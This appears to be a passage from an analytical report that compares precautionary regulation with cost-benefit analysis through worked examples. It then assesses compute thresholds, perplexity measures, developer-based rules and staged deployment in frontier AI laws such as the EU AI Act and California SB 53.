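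Cost-benefit analysis helps decide whether to protect something, and how much. The efficiency requirement helps only with choosing the measure, after a version of the precautionary principle has required protection and someone has set the protection target. It resembles *cost-effectiveness analysis*, which finds the cheapest way to reach a given result without putting a price on the result. For example, a relief agency that has to get food to an island can compare the costs of ships and aircraft without putting a price on the islanders' lives.

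| What the regulator needs | Cost-benefit analysis | Efficiency requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the harm | Yes | No, only enough evidence to meet the knowledge condition |
| Price for the harm | Yes | No |
| Effect of each measure | How much harm it prevents | Whether it meets the target |
| Cost of each measure | Yes | Yes, or at least which costs less |
| One scale of value | For benefits and costs together | For costs only |
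| Protection target | No, the analysis produces one | Yes |

### The solvent case, calculated both ways

Suppose, as in the minimax regret example, that contamination of the aquifer would cause a loss of €500 million, the tanks cost €10 million and the substitute costs €15 million. Cost-benefit analysis also requires a probability. If the total chance of contamination is 1 per cent when nobody acts, the expected loss is €5 million. Even a measure that removed the risk entirely would reduce the expected loss by only that amount, so neither the tanks nor the substitute is worth buying.

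Now suppose the total chance is 10 per cent, with 9.5 percentage points from the known leak route and 0.5 from the vapour route. The tanks prevent an expected loss of 47.5, which leaves a net benefit of 37.5. The substitute prevents the whole expected loss of 50, which leaves a net benefit of 35.

| Total chance of contamination | Net benefit of tanks | Net benefit of substitute | Cost-benefit choice | Efficiency choice, if the target is to block every plausible route |
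|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | −5 at best | −10 | Do nothing | Substitute |
| 10 per cent | 37.5 | 35 | Tanks | Substitute |

In the second row, the substitute costs 5 more than the tanks and closes a route with an expected loss of 2.5. A cost-benefit analyst would consider the extra protection a waste. Under the efficiency requirement, the regulator still chooses the substitute, because the tanks leave a plausible route open and are therefore excluded from the comparison.

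The first row is more awkward for Steel, because the regulator spends €15 million to avoid an expected loss of €5 million. If the figures of 1 per cent and €500 million were both reliable, the other €10 million could probably do more good elsewhere. The best defence of the substitute is that the figures are unreliable, because the vapour mechanism is unconfirmed and a hydrologist who estimates the probability at 1 per cent may have no better grounds than a colleague who estimates it at 10 per cent.

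### Steel's case against relying on expected benefits

Under the cost-benefit test, as Steel describes it, precaution is warranted "only if it can be shown" that its expected benefits outweigh its expected costs (quoted in Neil Manson's review of the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*). Nobody can show this without a well-tested model of the harm, so the harmful activity continues while researchers try.

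Steel supports this worry with a historical argument. As Boyer reports it, governments have often responded to serious environmental problems after long and costly delays, but have rarely rushed into regulation that was both unnecessary and seriously harmful. Steel concludes that policy needs a correction towards precaution. Munthe objects that nobody knows whether applying the principle would have improved matters, and complains that Steel offers no ethical argument in reply. The history still bears on the narrower charge that demands for proof cause delay.

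Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can reply that the method requires only the best available estimate, not proof. A US appeals court took this view in a case about the Securities and Exchange Commission's new rules for the governance of mutual funds. The commission argued that it could not reliably estimate what the rules would cost because it had no reliable basis for estimating how funds would comply. According to The Regulatory Review, the court replied that an agency has to choose the most plausible of the competing estimates and "hazard a guess as to which is correct."

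This reply answers the charge of paralysis, but it makes Steel's other complaint, that poorly tested figures can mislead, more pressing. In the solvent case, guesses of 1 per cent and 10 per cent lead to opposite decisions about whether to act. An analyst can report both, but no one can use the calculation to decide until someone chooses which guess to believe.

Cost-benefit analysis can also mislead when figures are missing. The legal scholar Sinden points out that the benefits of regulation tend to include things that are hard to count, such as premature deaths and extinct species, so comparing fully priced costs with partly priced benefits is of little use to a regulator. One study of US education rules, cited in The Regulatory Review, found that 71 per cent of the official analyses gave dollar values for costs and 4 per cent gave them for benefits. The author draws a different lesson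 from Sinden's worry and wants agencies to quantify more.

Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the precautionary principle itself causes paralysis, which is the strong half of the dilemma objection and almost the reverse of Steel's accusation. He adds that the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice what a new technology might destroy and overlook what they lose without it. Cost-benefit analysis has the advantage of counting all these effects together. A regulator using the efficiency requirement keeps some of that advantage by counting forgone benefits as costs, but those costs can only change the choice among measures that meet the target.

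Manson also suspects that Steel overcorrects. Steel would let scientists use cautious standards of evidence, tell governments to avoid rules that uncertainty can paralyse, and then have regulators apply a precautionary rule to the scientists' findings. Manson thinks this could count the same potential harm two or three times. Ranking precautions by cost doesn't add to this, because the ranking leaves the harm out, but it can't remove any double counting already in the target.

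### When the probabilities and prices are known

Steel's case is strongest when reliable probabilities and prices are missing. Suppose instead that hydrologists test their model at fifty similar factories and it predicts contamination very well, so the regulator has good reason to believe the figures of 9.5 and 0.5 per cent. Suppose also that people in the city agree that €500 million is a fair value for the aquifer. It is then less clear whether the regulator should still choose the substitute over the tanks.

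The Meta-Precautionary Principle doesn't settle this, because uncertainty is no longer the obstacle. But the version of the precautionary principle in use may still apply, because it requires a plausible mechanism, and measuring how often a mechanism operates doesn't make it less plausible. If the target stays the same, the regulator must pay an extra 5 to avoid an expected loss that everyone agrees is 2.5.

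The regulator could instead switch to cost-benefit analysis once the figures are good enough. The city would then pay to block the vapour route while its probability was unknown and stop paying when the probability turned out to be 0.5 per cent. That would be reasonable, since learning that a danger is small is a good reason to spend less on it. But scientific uncertainty is a matter of degree in Steel's account, so someone would have to decide how well tested a model must be before the regulator switches methods. Two regulators with the same evidence could switch at different times and choose different measures.

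Boyer asks a similar question about how the precautionary principle relates to *risk aversion*, the willingness to give up some expected gain to avoid a large loss. A risk-averse person would rather lose $1 for certain than take an even chance of winning or losing $1,000. If losing $1,000 would be a catastrophe, the precautionary choice seems to be the same. Boyer wonders whether precaution naturally extends risk aversion to cases without known probabilities, and what to do if the two conflict at the boundary between known and unknown probabilities.

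The legal scholar Daniel Cole's essay, *Reconciling Cost-Benefit Analysis with the Precautionary Principle*, suggests that cost-benefit analysis can itself account for a society's aversion to risk. In the solvent case, a simple way to do this is to count contamination as a larger loss than its price. At a total chance of 10 per cent, doubling the loss from 500 to 1,000 gives the tanks and the substitute the same net benefit of 85, and any greater weight favours the substitute. At a total chance of 1 per cent, with one-twentieth of that chance still on the vapour route, the weighted loss would have to exceed 10,000 to favour the substitute. Risk aversion can therefore make the two methods agree when the danger is fairly likely, but at low probabilities the weight must be so large that the original price hardly matters.

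### Can everything have a price?

Steel also denies that all the values at stake can be converted to money. Munthe counts a "more generous concept of value" among the advantages of his approach over standard analysis. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, distinguishes three complaints that people often confuse. Officials may not know enough to put a price on a benefit. They may know what people would pay for it but doubt that willingness to pay is the right measure. Or they may think that some goods differ so much in kind that no sum of money is equivalent to them, a claim philosophers call *incommensurability*.

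Sunstein accepts much of the second complaint. Suppose people in wheelchairs would each pay $200 a year to use public bathrooms without help. He does not think this shows that the benefit is worth $200 a person. Being able to use the bathrooms without help might improve their lives far more than that amount reflects, and disability law is partly meant to give people equal opportunities, whatever they would pay for them.

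His practical answer on incommensurability is that a government that protects something will spend a definite amount on it, so it helps to know whether that amount is $1 million or $20 million. The figure helps in making trade-offs and doesn't imply that dignity and money are the same sort of thing. Agencies also don't put a price on anyone's life when they use the $9 million "value of a statistical life." They get that figure by taking evidence that people would pay about $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and multiplying by 100,000.

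That answer works well for small, familiar risks, because workers and consumers make choices about them every day. Nobody regularly buys or sells small reductions in the chance of losing a city's aquifer, so there is much less evidence for the figure of €500 million. The efficiency requirement is useful here because it lets the regulator compare the tanks and the substitute without that figure.

But the costs of precautions can be incommensurable too. Suppose the €15 million substitute irritates the lungs of forty workers, while another solvent costs €18 million, doesn't irritate anyone's lungs and protects the aquifer just as well. Neither option is better on both money and health. To say which is less costly, the regulator must judge whether sparing forty workers is worth €3 million, the kind of judgment that Steel's second argument was supposed to avoid. Under the efficiency requirement,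 the regulator doesn't have to price the harm that triggered precaution, but still needs a common measure for the precautions' side effects unless one option does at least as well on every count.

### The carbon tax and two kinds of catastrophe

Carbon taxes show how the two methods differ in a policy dispute. Under cost-benefit analysis, the tax should reflect the *social cost of carbon*, the estimated damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Sunstein reports that the US government's central estimate was about $23 in 2010, within a range of $6 to $66, and had risen to about $36 three years later.

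Pezzey (2025) expects such figures always to be disputed, because human behaviour follows no laws reliable enough for economists to model climate damage over a century. Pezzey would rather have governments agree on a physical climate target, work out the cheapest path to it, and base carbon prices on the cost of cutting one more tonne of emissions along that path. This approach, called cost-effectiveness analysis, is close to Steel's efficiency requirement with the climate target as the protection target. Pezzey calls it "no panacea" but thinks it avoids an "illusion of optimality". Economists no longer need to price climate damage a century ahead, though they still have to estimate the costs of cutting emissions, and those estimates can also be wrong.

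Steel's carbon tax passes the consistency test because he counts climate change as a potential catastrophe, but not the loss of 1 to 3.5 per cent of world output. Manson asks what makes something a health or an economic catastrophe, and how to compare the two. Manson objects that Steel's two examples, though they may seem obvious, do not make the concept of a catastrophe clear.

The cost of the tax can sound large or small depending on how it is expressed. If the world economy produces $100 trillion a year, 3.5 per cent of it is $3.5 trillion, more than most countries produce. If the economy grows by 3 per cent a year, the same loss means the world reaches a given level of income a little over a year later.

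Steel could answer Manson by asking of the tax, as he does of climate change, whether it could severely harm many millions of people. Lost world output is a poor guide to this, because a 3.5 per cent loss that fell on wealthy consumers would not cause such harm, while a smaller loss might if it left the poorest households unable to afford fuel or food. In that case, the regulator could look for a tax design that compensates those households.

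This test compares economic and physical harms by their effects on people, without converting either to money. It still leaves "severe" and "many millions" vague, so Manson's objection remains strong for borderline policies. This vagueness directly affects the efficiency requirement, because regulators who disagree about whether an expensive tax is an economic catastrophe will compare the costs of different lists of measures.

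### Break-even probability

A regulator who can put a price on the harm but doesn't know its probability can calculate the *break-even probability*, which is the chance of harm at which a precaution's expected benefit equals its cost. For a measure that removes the whole danger, it is the cost divided by the loss. The substitute costs 15 and prevents a loss of 500, so it breaks even against doing nothing at 3 per cent. The hydrologists then only have to judge whether the chance of contamination is above or below 3 per cent, without defending a specific figure.

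Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions for regulatory analysis, gives US agencies a more general form of this method. It tells them to work out how small a rule's unquantified benefits could be before its net benefits fell to zero. The missing number may be a probability, the value of a benefit, or the number of people a rule would help. In 2015 the Food and Drug Administration used break-even analysis for a rule on preventing food contamination. According to The Regulatory Review, this let the agency state how effective the rule had to be without assuming precise probabilities for rare outbreaks.

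Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, wants agencies to use the method with more discipline. He argues that it works best when they can put an upper or lower bound on the missing benefit. If a rule costs $200 million and its benefits are worth at least that much, the exact figure doesn't matter. Without bounds, agencies can compare the benefit with something that already has a dollar value, such as a statistical life. If that fails, they can at least say what information is missing and under what conditions the rule would be justified.

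One of Sunstein's examples is a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected it to cost $546 million to $620 million and to bring benefits of $265 million to $396 million. The department went ahead partly because the victims were often small children, sometimes with a parent driving. Sunstein puts the shortfall at $200 million or more on most reasonable assumptions, and $200 million equals about 22 statistical lives at $9 million each. The department did not carry out a formal break-even analysis, but this figure would have shown how large a shortfall its other reasons had to justify.

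In *Breaking Bad?*, a response to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubts that officials who cannot estimate a probability will be much better at setting bounds on it. They may leave out unlikely disasters, as they did before the September 11 attacks and the Fukushima meltdowns. Groups tend to ignore dissenters, and years without an accident can make a rare danger look negligible.

He also warns against looking only at the most likely size of the harm. Suppose the chance of contamination is 4 per cent, and contamination would probably cause damage of 200 but has a one in ten chance of causing 5,000. Taking 200 as the loss gives an expected loss of 8, well below the substitute's cost of 15. But the average loss is 680, which makes the expected loss 27.2, so the substitute is clearly worth its cost.

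Farber also distrusts Sunstein's comparisons, because the answer depends on how the question is put. A modest improvement in water quality may seem obviously worth less than a human life. But if people would pay the price of one cigarette, about 25 cents, to keep a gallon of a nasty pollutant out of a lake, and ten factories each discharge 12,000 gallons a day, then stopping the discharges would be worth about $11 million a year, more than the value of a statistical life.

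Break-even analysis can also turn a choice among several measures into a yes-or-no decision. When the US Justice Department proposed standards to prevent rape in prisons, the standards passed the break-even test so easily that some commentators asked for stronger ones. The department refused, for reasons Farber finds dubious. The solvent case shows the opposite risk, doing too much. The total chance of 10 per cent is far above the substitute's break-even probability of 3 per cent, but the tanks have a higher net benefit. To see this, the regulator needs a separate break-even probability for the vapour route. The substitute costs 5 more than the tanks, so it is the better choice only if the vapour route carries a chance of more than 1 per cent.

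The regulator has less evidence for that 1 per cent than for any other figure. If experts put the chance of contamination by vapour anywhere between 0.01 and 5 per cent, break-even analysis shows what they disagree about but cannot settle the choice.

### A price for avoiding extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies cost-benefit reasoning to the most extreme harm. He starts with the standard figure of about $10 million for an American life, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than the country's annual output per head, about $85,000. His main calculation gives no weight to future generations.

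Spending is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger, so Jones has to assume how much it would. In his baseline case there is a single 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of this risk, and spending equal to one year's output would remove a quarter of it. Each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, while giving up consumption becomes more painful, so there is a best amount to spend, which is 15.8 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) every year for the decade.

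| Assumed risk of extinction without spending | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0 |
| 0.5 per cent | 8.3 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 15.8 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 23.2 per cent |

Solving Jones's equation with his other baseline figures gives a break-even risk of about 0.24 per cent, below which it is best to spend nothing. A government could therefore move from no programme to one that takes a twelfth of its economy because its advisers raised their risk estimate from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent.

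Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones ran ten million simulations with different values. When he drew the risk evenly from between 0 and 2 per cent, optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. When he raised the upper limit to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP. He also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. The simulations are good evidence that spending something is worthwhile under many assumptions. A government can use them to decide how much to spend only if it accepts Jones's ranges, and nobody has data on how often AI causes extinction or how much a given budget would help.

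The break-even risk for developing AI at all varies even more. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) considers AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Under one common assumption about how much people value extra consumption, people should accept a risk of up to 33 per cent. If extra consumption matters less to people who are already rich, the limit falls to 2 per cent or lower. It rises back to about 25 per cent if AI also halves death rates, because people would then be trading one risk of dying for another.

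Jones's spending model treats all efforts to reduce the risk as one budget, so it gives no reason to prefer one safety measure to another. The efficiency requirement could help with that choice, but only after someone has specified a goal for the measures. It would not show whether achieving that goal was worth 1 or 15 per cent of GDP.

### Does the target bring cost-benefit analysis back?

A critic could argue that Steel's regulator has still done a cost-benefit analysis, because its choice of target implies a value for the aquifer that it never states. The regulator spends €5 million more than it would have spent on the tanks because it requires every plausible route to be blocked. The critic says this makes sense only if closing the vapour route is worth at least €5 million. If the chance of contamination by that route is 0.5 per cent, the regulator must value the aquifer at €1,000 million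 or more.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show how the regulator made the decision. Someone who gives up €50 to keep a promise has not necessarily estimated that the promise was worth more than €50. Anyone can calculate an implied price for almost any choice afterwards. The regulator may have decided that the safety of a city's only aquifer should not depend on an unconfirmed mechanism being harmless, and considered prices later.

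A better test is what the regulator would do if the price changed. Suppose the substitute turns out to cost 100, expensive but not catastrophic. If the regulator then decides that blocking the known route is enough, it has judged that closing the vapour route is worth less than 90. It has compared benefits with costs, even if nobody wrote down a probability. If it keeps the target, the charge that it is weighing benefits against costs fails, but it has to defend paying 90 for protection against something that may never happen.

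Under Steel's account, the regulator keeps the target as long as the cost does not make the measure inconsistent. Real governments would often relax the target at much lower costs, and it is hard to blame them. The charge therefore probably holds for much of the practice, but only partly for the theory.

Environmental economists have a related idea called the *safe minimum standard*, under which a government rules out options known to be dangerous, for example by never letting a fish stock fall below a certain size. Farber cites a stricter view, on which the standard holds where people agree that a resource is a human necessity, and a softer one, on which approaching the limit only triggers a closer look at costs and benefits. A regulator could likewise commit to blocking every plausible route up to a stated cost, say €50 million, and require a full review above it. Cost would then openly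 influence the target, but the regulator would need a probability for the vapour route only if the cost exceeded €50 million.

The critic's calculation is also useful as a check. A regulator can choose the target first, then publish the aquifer value it implies under several assumptions. If the chance of contamination by vapour is 0.5 per cent, the implied value is at least €1,000 million, which many cities would accept. If the chance is one in a million, the implied value is at least €5 trillion, and the regulator should reconsider whether the mechanism was plausible enough to include.

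## Compute thresholds for frontier AI: cost and protection

Lawmakers who want to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, must specify which models they mean. Most have used a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which legal or voluntary duties apply to a model or its developer. The unit is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak speed of a leading AI chip from 2022, would take about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and ten thousand such chips would take just under four months.

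The cost and protection of a compute threshold come from the duties it triggers, and both depend on which models it covers. In a hypothetical example, twenty models exist, five of which could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the duties cost $2 million per model. A low threshold covers twelve models, including four of the dangerous ones, for $24 million. A higher threshold covers five models, including the same four, for $10 million. Both thresholds give four-fifths of whatever protection the duties would bring if they applied to all five dangerous models.

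The efficiency requirement favours the higher threshold if the protection target is to cover those four models. If the target is to cover every dangerous model, neither threshold meets it, so the $14 million saving is irrelevant.

### The laws at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can argue that its model does not pose this risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can also designate models that fall below it.

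California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) counts the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. Most duties apply only to a "large" developer, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the state's RAISE Act, uses the same definitions. Illinois also has the revenue condition, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

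| Law | Revenue condition | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | $500 million for most duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
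| New York RAISE Act | $500 million for most duties | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours, register, and pay a share of the regulator's costs | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $500 million for most duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, hire an independent auditor every year | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The California and New York laws leave a lot to the developer. A large developer must write a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage from one incident, and then follow it. A company could therefore comply by following a weak framework. If it weakened a strong one, it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have barred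 the release of models posing unreasonable catastrophic risks, but the governor vetoed it, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025).

These duties would fall between the warning label and the greenhouses in the pesticide case. They inform the public and make a company's promises enforceable, but they don't keep a dangerous model off the market unless the company has promised to do so. The EU's duty to reduce risks and the Illinois audit are more demanding. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as the most significant difference between Illinois and the other two states.

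### What the duties cost, and how many models they cover

California's official figures cover only the state's own spending. Its Justice Department expected to need about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards, for eight staff and outside consultants. New York will charge large developers proportionate shares of its administrative costs. If those costs were $2 million a year and a single developer with revenue of $500 million paid them all, it would spend 0.4 per cent of its revenue.

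Developers' own costs are much harder to estimate. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the California bill, called the bill's requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing." The group has an interest in playing down the costs. If companies already do most of what the law requires, the law costs them little but also adds little protection, apart from making it harder for them to stop. Illinois's annual audit is the requirement most likely to add a new cost.

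California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations. The California bill's sponsor put the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a $1 million fine would add less than 1 per cent to that cost. This limits both the financial cost of a single violation and the fine's deterrent effect.

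Companies may not have to pay for the same work several times. Illinois will let developers satisfy its rules by complying with federal rules that are equivalent or stricter, including rules on audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California and New York make similar allowances for incident reports. Adding up the cost of each law would therefore overstate the total.

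In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. The lower threshold would cover roughly twice as many models. It would probably not cost twice as much, because a company writes one safety framework for all its models and many companies with a model above 10²⁵ will also have one above 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that rises with the largest training run to date. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, it would add a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year.

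*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, reproduced by Public.Law, requires the state to publish a list of the large developers that have registered, so an official count of companies should be available in 2027.

### Capability without the computation

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter because developers can estimate training computation before they start, outsiders can check it to some extent, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. They did not want regulators to rely on the number alone when deciding what a developer must do. Sara Hooker replied the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold would soon pick out the wrong models.

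Evidence since then has mostly strengthened Hooker's side. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its base model has 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The usual rule of thumb, six times the product of these two numbers, puts that training at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. R1 scored 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a far larger model released a month later, scored 137.6. The margins of error overlap, but a compute threshold set between these two models would not have sorted them by ability.

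Better training methods are one reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast they improve, which imply that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. At that rate, an ability that first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations needs only 10²⁵ after 20 to 27 months. The estimates agree closely, but their agreement is limited evidence because one is what Anthropic's chief executive calls a guess and another is based on the prices of using open models. Another analysis, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, suggests a far higher rate for developers catching up with the frontier. At that rate, the same tenfold drop would take about seven months.

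A developer can also reduce the computation it needs through *distillation*, which trains a small model on a large model's answers instead of teaching it the same skills from scratch. The preamble to the EU Act counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data toward the total. California's definition mentions the original training run and later modifications, so it is less clear whether it includes the computation used to produce answers with someone else's large model.

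Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computation when people run it, and none of these training thresholds measures that computation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which works longer on each answer than GPT-5.5, scored 161.7 on Epoch AI's index against 158.7 for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since those models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without extended reasoning.

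A narrower version of Heim and Koessler's case still holds. The compute figure is easy to check and available early, which matters for a law that has to give developers notice. It is better for identifying the companies at the frontier than for finding every model with a dangerous ability.

### What OpenAI's pretraining data imply

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure, perplexity, and published figures for it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning.

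*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February, seven times as fast. The evaluation group METR analysed the figures, which cover 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code.

The effect on a fixed threshold depends on what caused the jump. If OpenAI used more computation, its new models are further above 10²⁶ and the law still covers them. If it found better methods, other developers may learn to match its models with less computation, and some of their models could fall below the threshold. Perplexity figures alone are not enough to tell which happened. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a plausible explanation that combines the two. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining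 for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing capacity at once. Much of the jump would then be a one-off, so it would be a mistake to conclude that thresholds now become obsolete seven times faster.

The sample is also small. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers noted on 5 December that two broader capability indexes show no matching break in trend. They tentatively suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output.

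The earlier, flat part of the curve is stronger evidence against equating pretraining with ability. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over the same period, the score on Epoch's index rose from 126 to 153. Most of that gain must have come from later training and reasoning. The state laws at least count reinforcement learning, which perplexity misses, towards the 10²⁶ threshold.

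A METR employee quoted in the same post prefers perplexity to computation as the trigger because it reflects gains in efficiency. But companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their perplexity figures are hard to compare, and a test on private code is hard for a regulator to verify. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls perplexity an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises one of his arguments, that developers would push harder on reinforcement learning instead.

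In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52 per cent as fast as the best scores across all the downloadable reasoning models, with a likely range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov doubts that this can be assumed to hold for the leading companies, but if it did, even a strict cap on perplexity would only about halve the speed of progress.

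### Regulating the developer instead

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) proposes applying duties to companies with certain characteristics, such as very high spending on AI research, instead of to models above a certain size. A company that spends billions would then have to manage the risks of everything it does, including small distilled models and experiments it never releases.

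The state laws already partly do this, but a developer must meet both conditions before the full duties apply. A well-funded start-up with no sales could train a model with 10²⁷ operations and have to give California only a basic report for each model and prompt reports of incidents. A spending test would cover that start-up, because training on that scale is expensive. Neither test would cover a small company that used published methods to build a dangerous model cheaply. California's legislature acknowledged this gap, finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

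A spending test is probably cheaper to administer, since accountants can apply it once a year without measuring each training run. It may cost companies more because it also covers harmless projects. A rule that applies to companies with either high spending or a large training run would leave fewer gaps in coverage than one that requires both, but it would also cover more companies.

### Cost and protection: 10²⁵ or 10²⁶?

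The evidence about cost and protection varies a great deal in quality.

| Question | Best available answer | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to California of enforcing its law | About $2 million a year | Official estimate |
| Largest fine per violation | $1 million in California, $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | Set by law |
| Models covered by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 above 10²⁵, 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ | Forecast from 2025 |
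| Time until an ability that needed 10²⁶ operations needs only 10²⁵ | 20 to 27 months, possibly about 7 | Calculated from disputed estimates |
| Developers' own compliance costs | Small if they already do the work voluntarily, more with audits | No firm figure |
| Share of dangerous models above either threshold | Less than all, if abilities keep getting cheaper | Unknown |
| How much the duties reduce the chance of catastrophe | | Unknown |

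If thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ impose the same duties, the higher one cannot cost more, because every model above 10²⁶ is also above 10²⁵. This is true under any assumption about compliance costs, so we can compare the two without the missing figures. When both thresholds cover all the models that matter, 10²⁶ is the cheaper choice. This doesn't make California's law a cheaper substitute for the EU's, because their duties differ.

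Whether both thresholds cover the same models depends on the aim. If the aim is to watch the companies at the frontier, 10²⁶ should be enough for now, and the threshold can rise as training runs grow. California has chosen this aim. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates each year so that the definition applies to models at the frontier.

If the aim is to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as the computation needed to reach that ability falls. At a halving time of eight months, the computation needed falls by a factor of almost three each year. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would extend coverage by about two years on the slower estimates and perhaps seven months on the fastest. After that, a developer could reach the same ability below the new threshold. A regulator with this aim would need to test what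 models can do, and could use computation only to decide which ones to test first.

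## Staged deployment of frontier AI: cost and protection

*Staged deployment* means releasing a model to successively larger groups, with a check before each expansion. The developer gives a small group access, observes what the model and its users do, and compares the results with criteria it set beforehand. If the model meets them, the developer gives more people access; otherwise it fixes the problem or leaves access as it is.

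Staging protects people partly by limiting how many can misuse the model at first. But if the model would help criminals once everybody has it, delaying general release by nine weeks only delays the harm by nine weeks, unless somebody uses that time to prevent it.

Staging also produces information, which can change the developer's next decision. When the developer has no reliable probability of serious misuse, staging may be the only way to discover a problem while it is still small. A developer that knew the probability could weigh it before releasing anything and would learn little from a trial.

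How much a developer can learn from a trial depends on who takes part. Suppose 200 organisations use a model and none causes serious harm. By a common statistical rule, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1.5 per cent of such users would cause serious harm. Among a million similar users, that could still be about 15,000. If the developer chose the 200 because they were trustworthy, the trial provides even less evidence about how other users would behave.

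### When a stage cannot stop the next one

Suppose a company gives fifty partners a model in April and promises it to everyone on 1 June, whatever happens. Even if the partners find serious problems, the release won't change, so the stage provides no protection through information. It could still meet a modest protection target, such as giving defenders eight weeks to prepare, but it couldn't keep a dangerous model from the public.

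To check whether a deployment stage offers protection, a regulator can ask the developer which finding would cancel the next release and who has the authority to cancel it. If the developer can't answer, the regulator should treat the stage as only a delay.

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. Citing the risk of misuse, OpenAI published only the smallest version in February, followed by larger ones in May and August. It released the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had published their own copy of the full-size model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* traces Anthropic's approach in 2026 to OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2.

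### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

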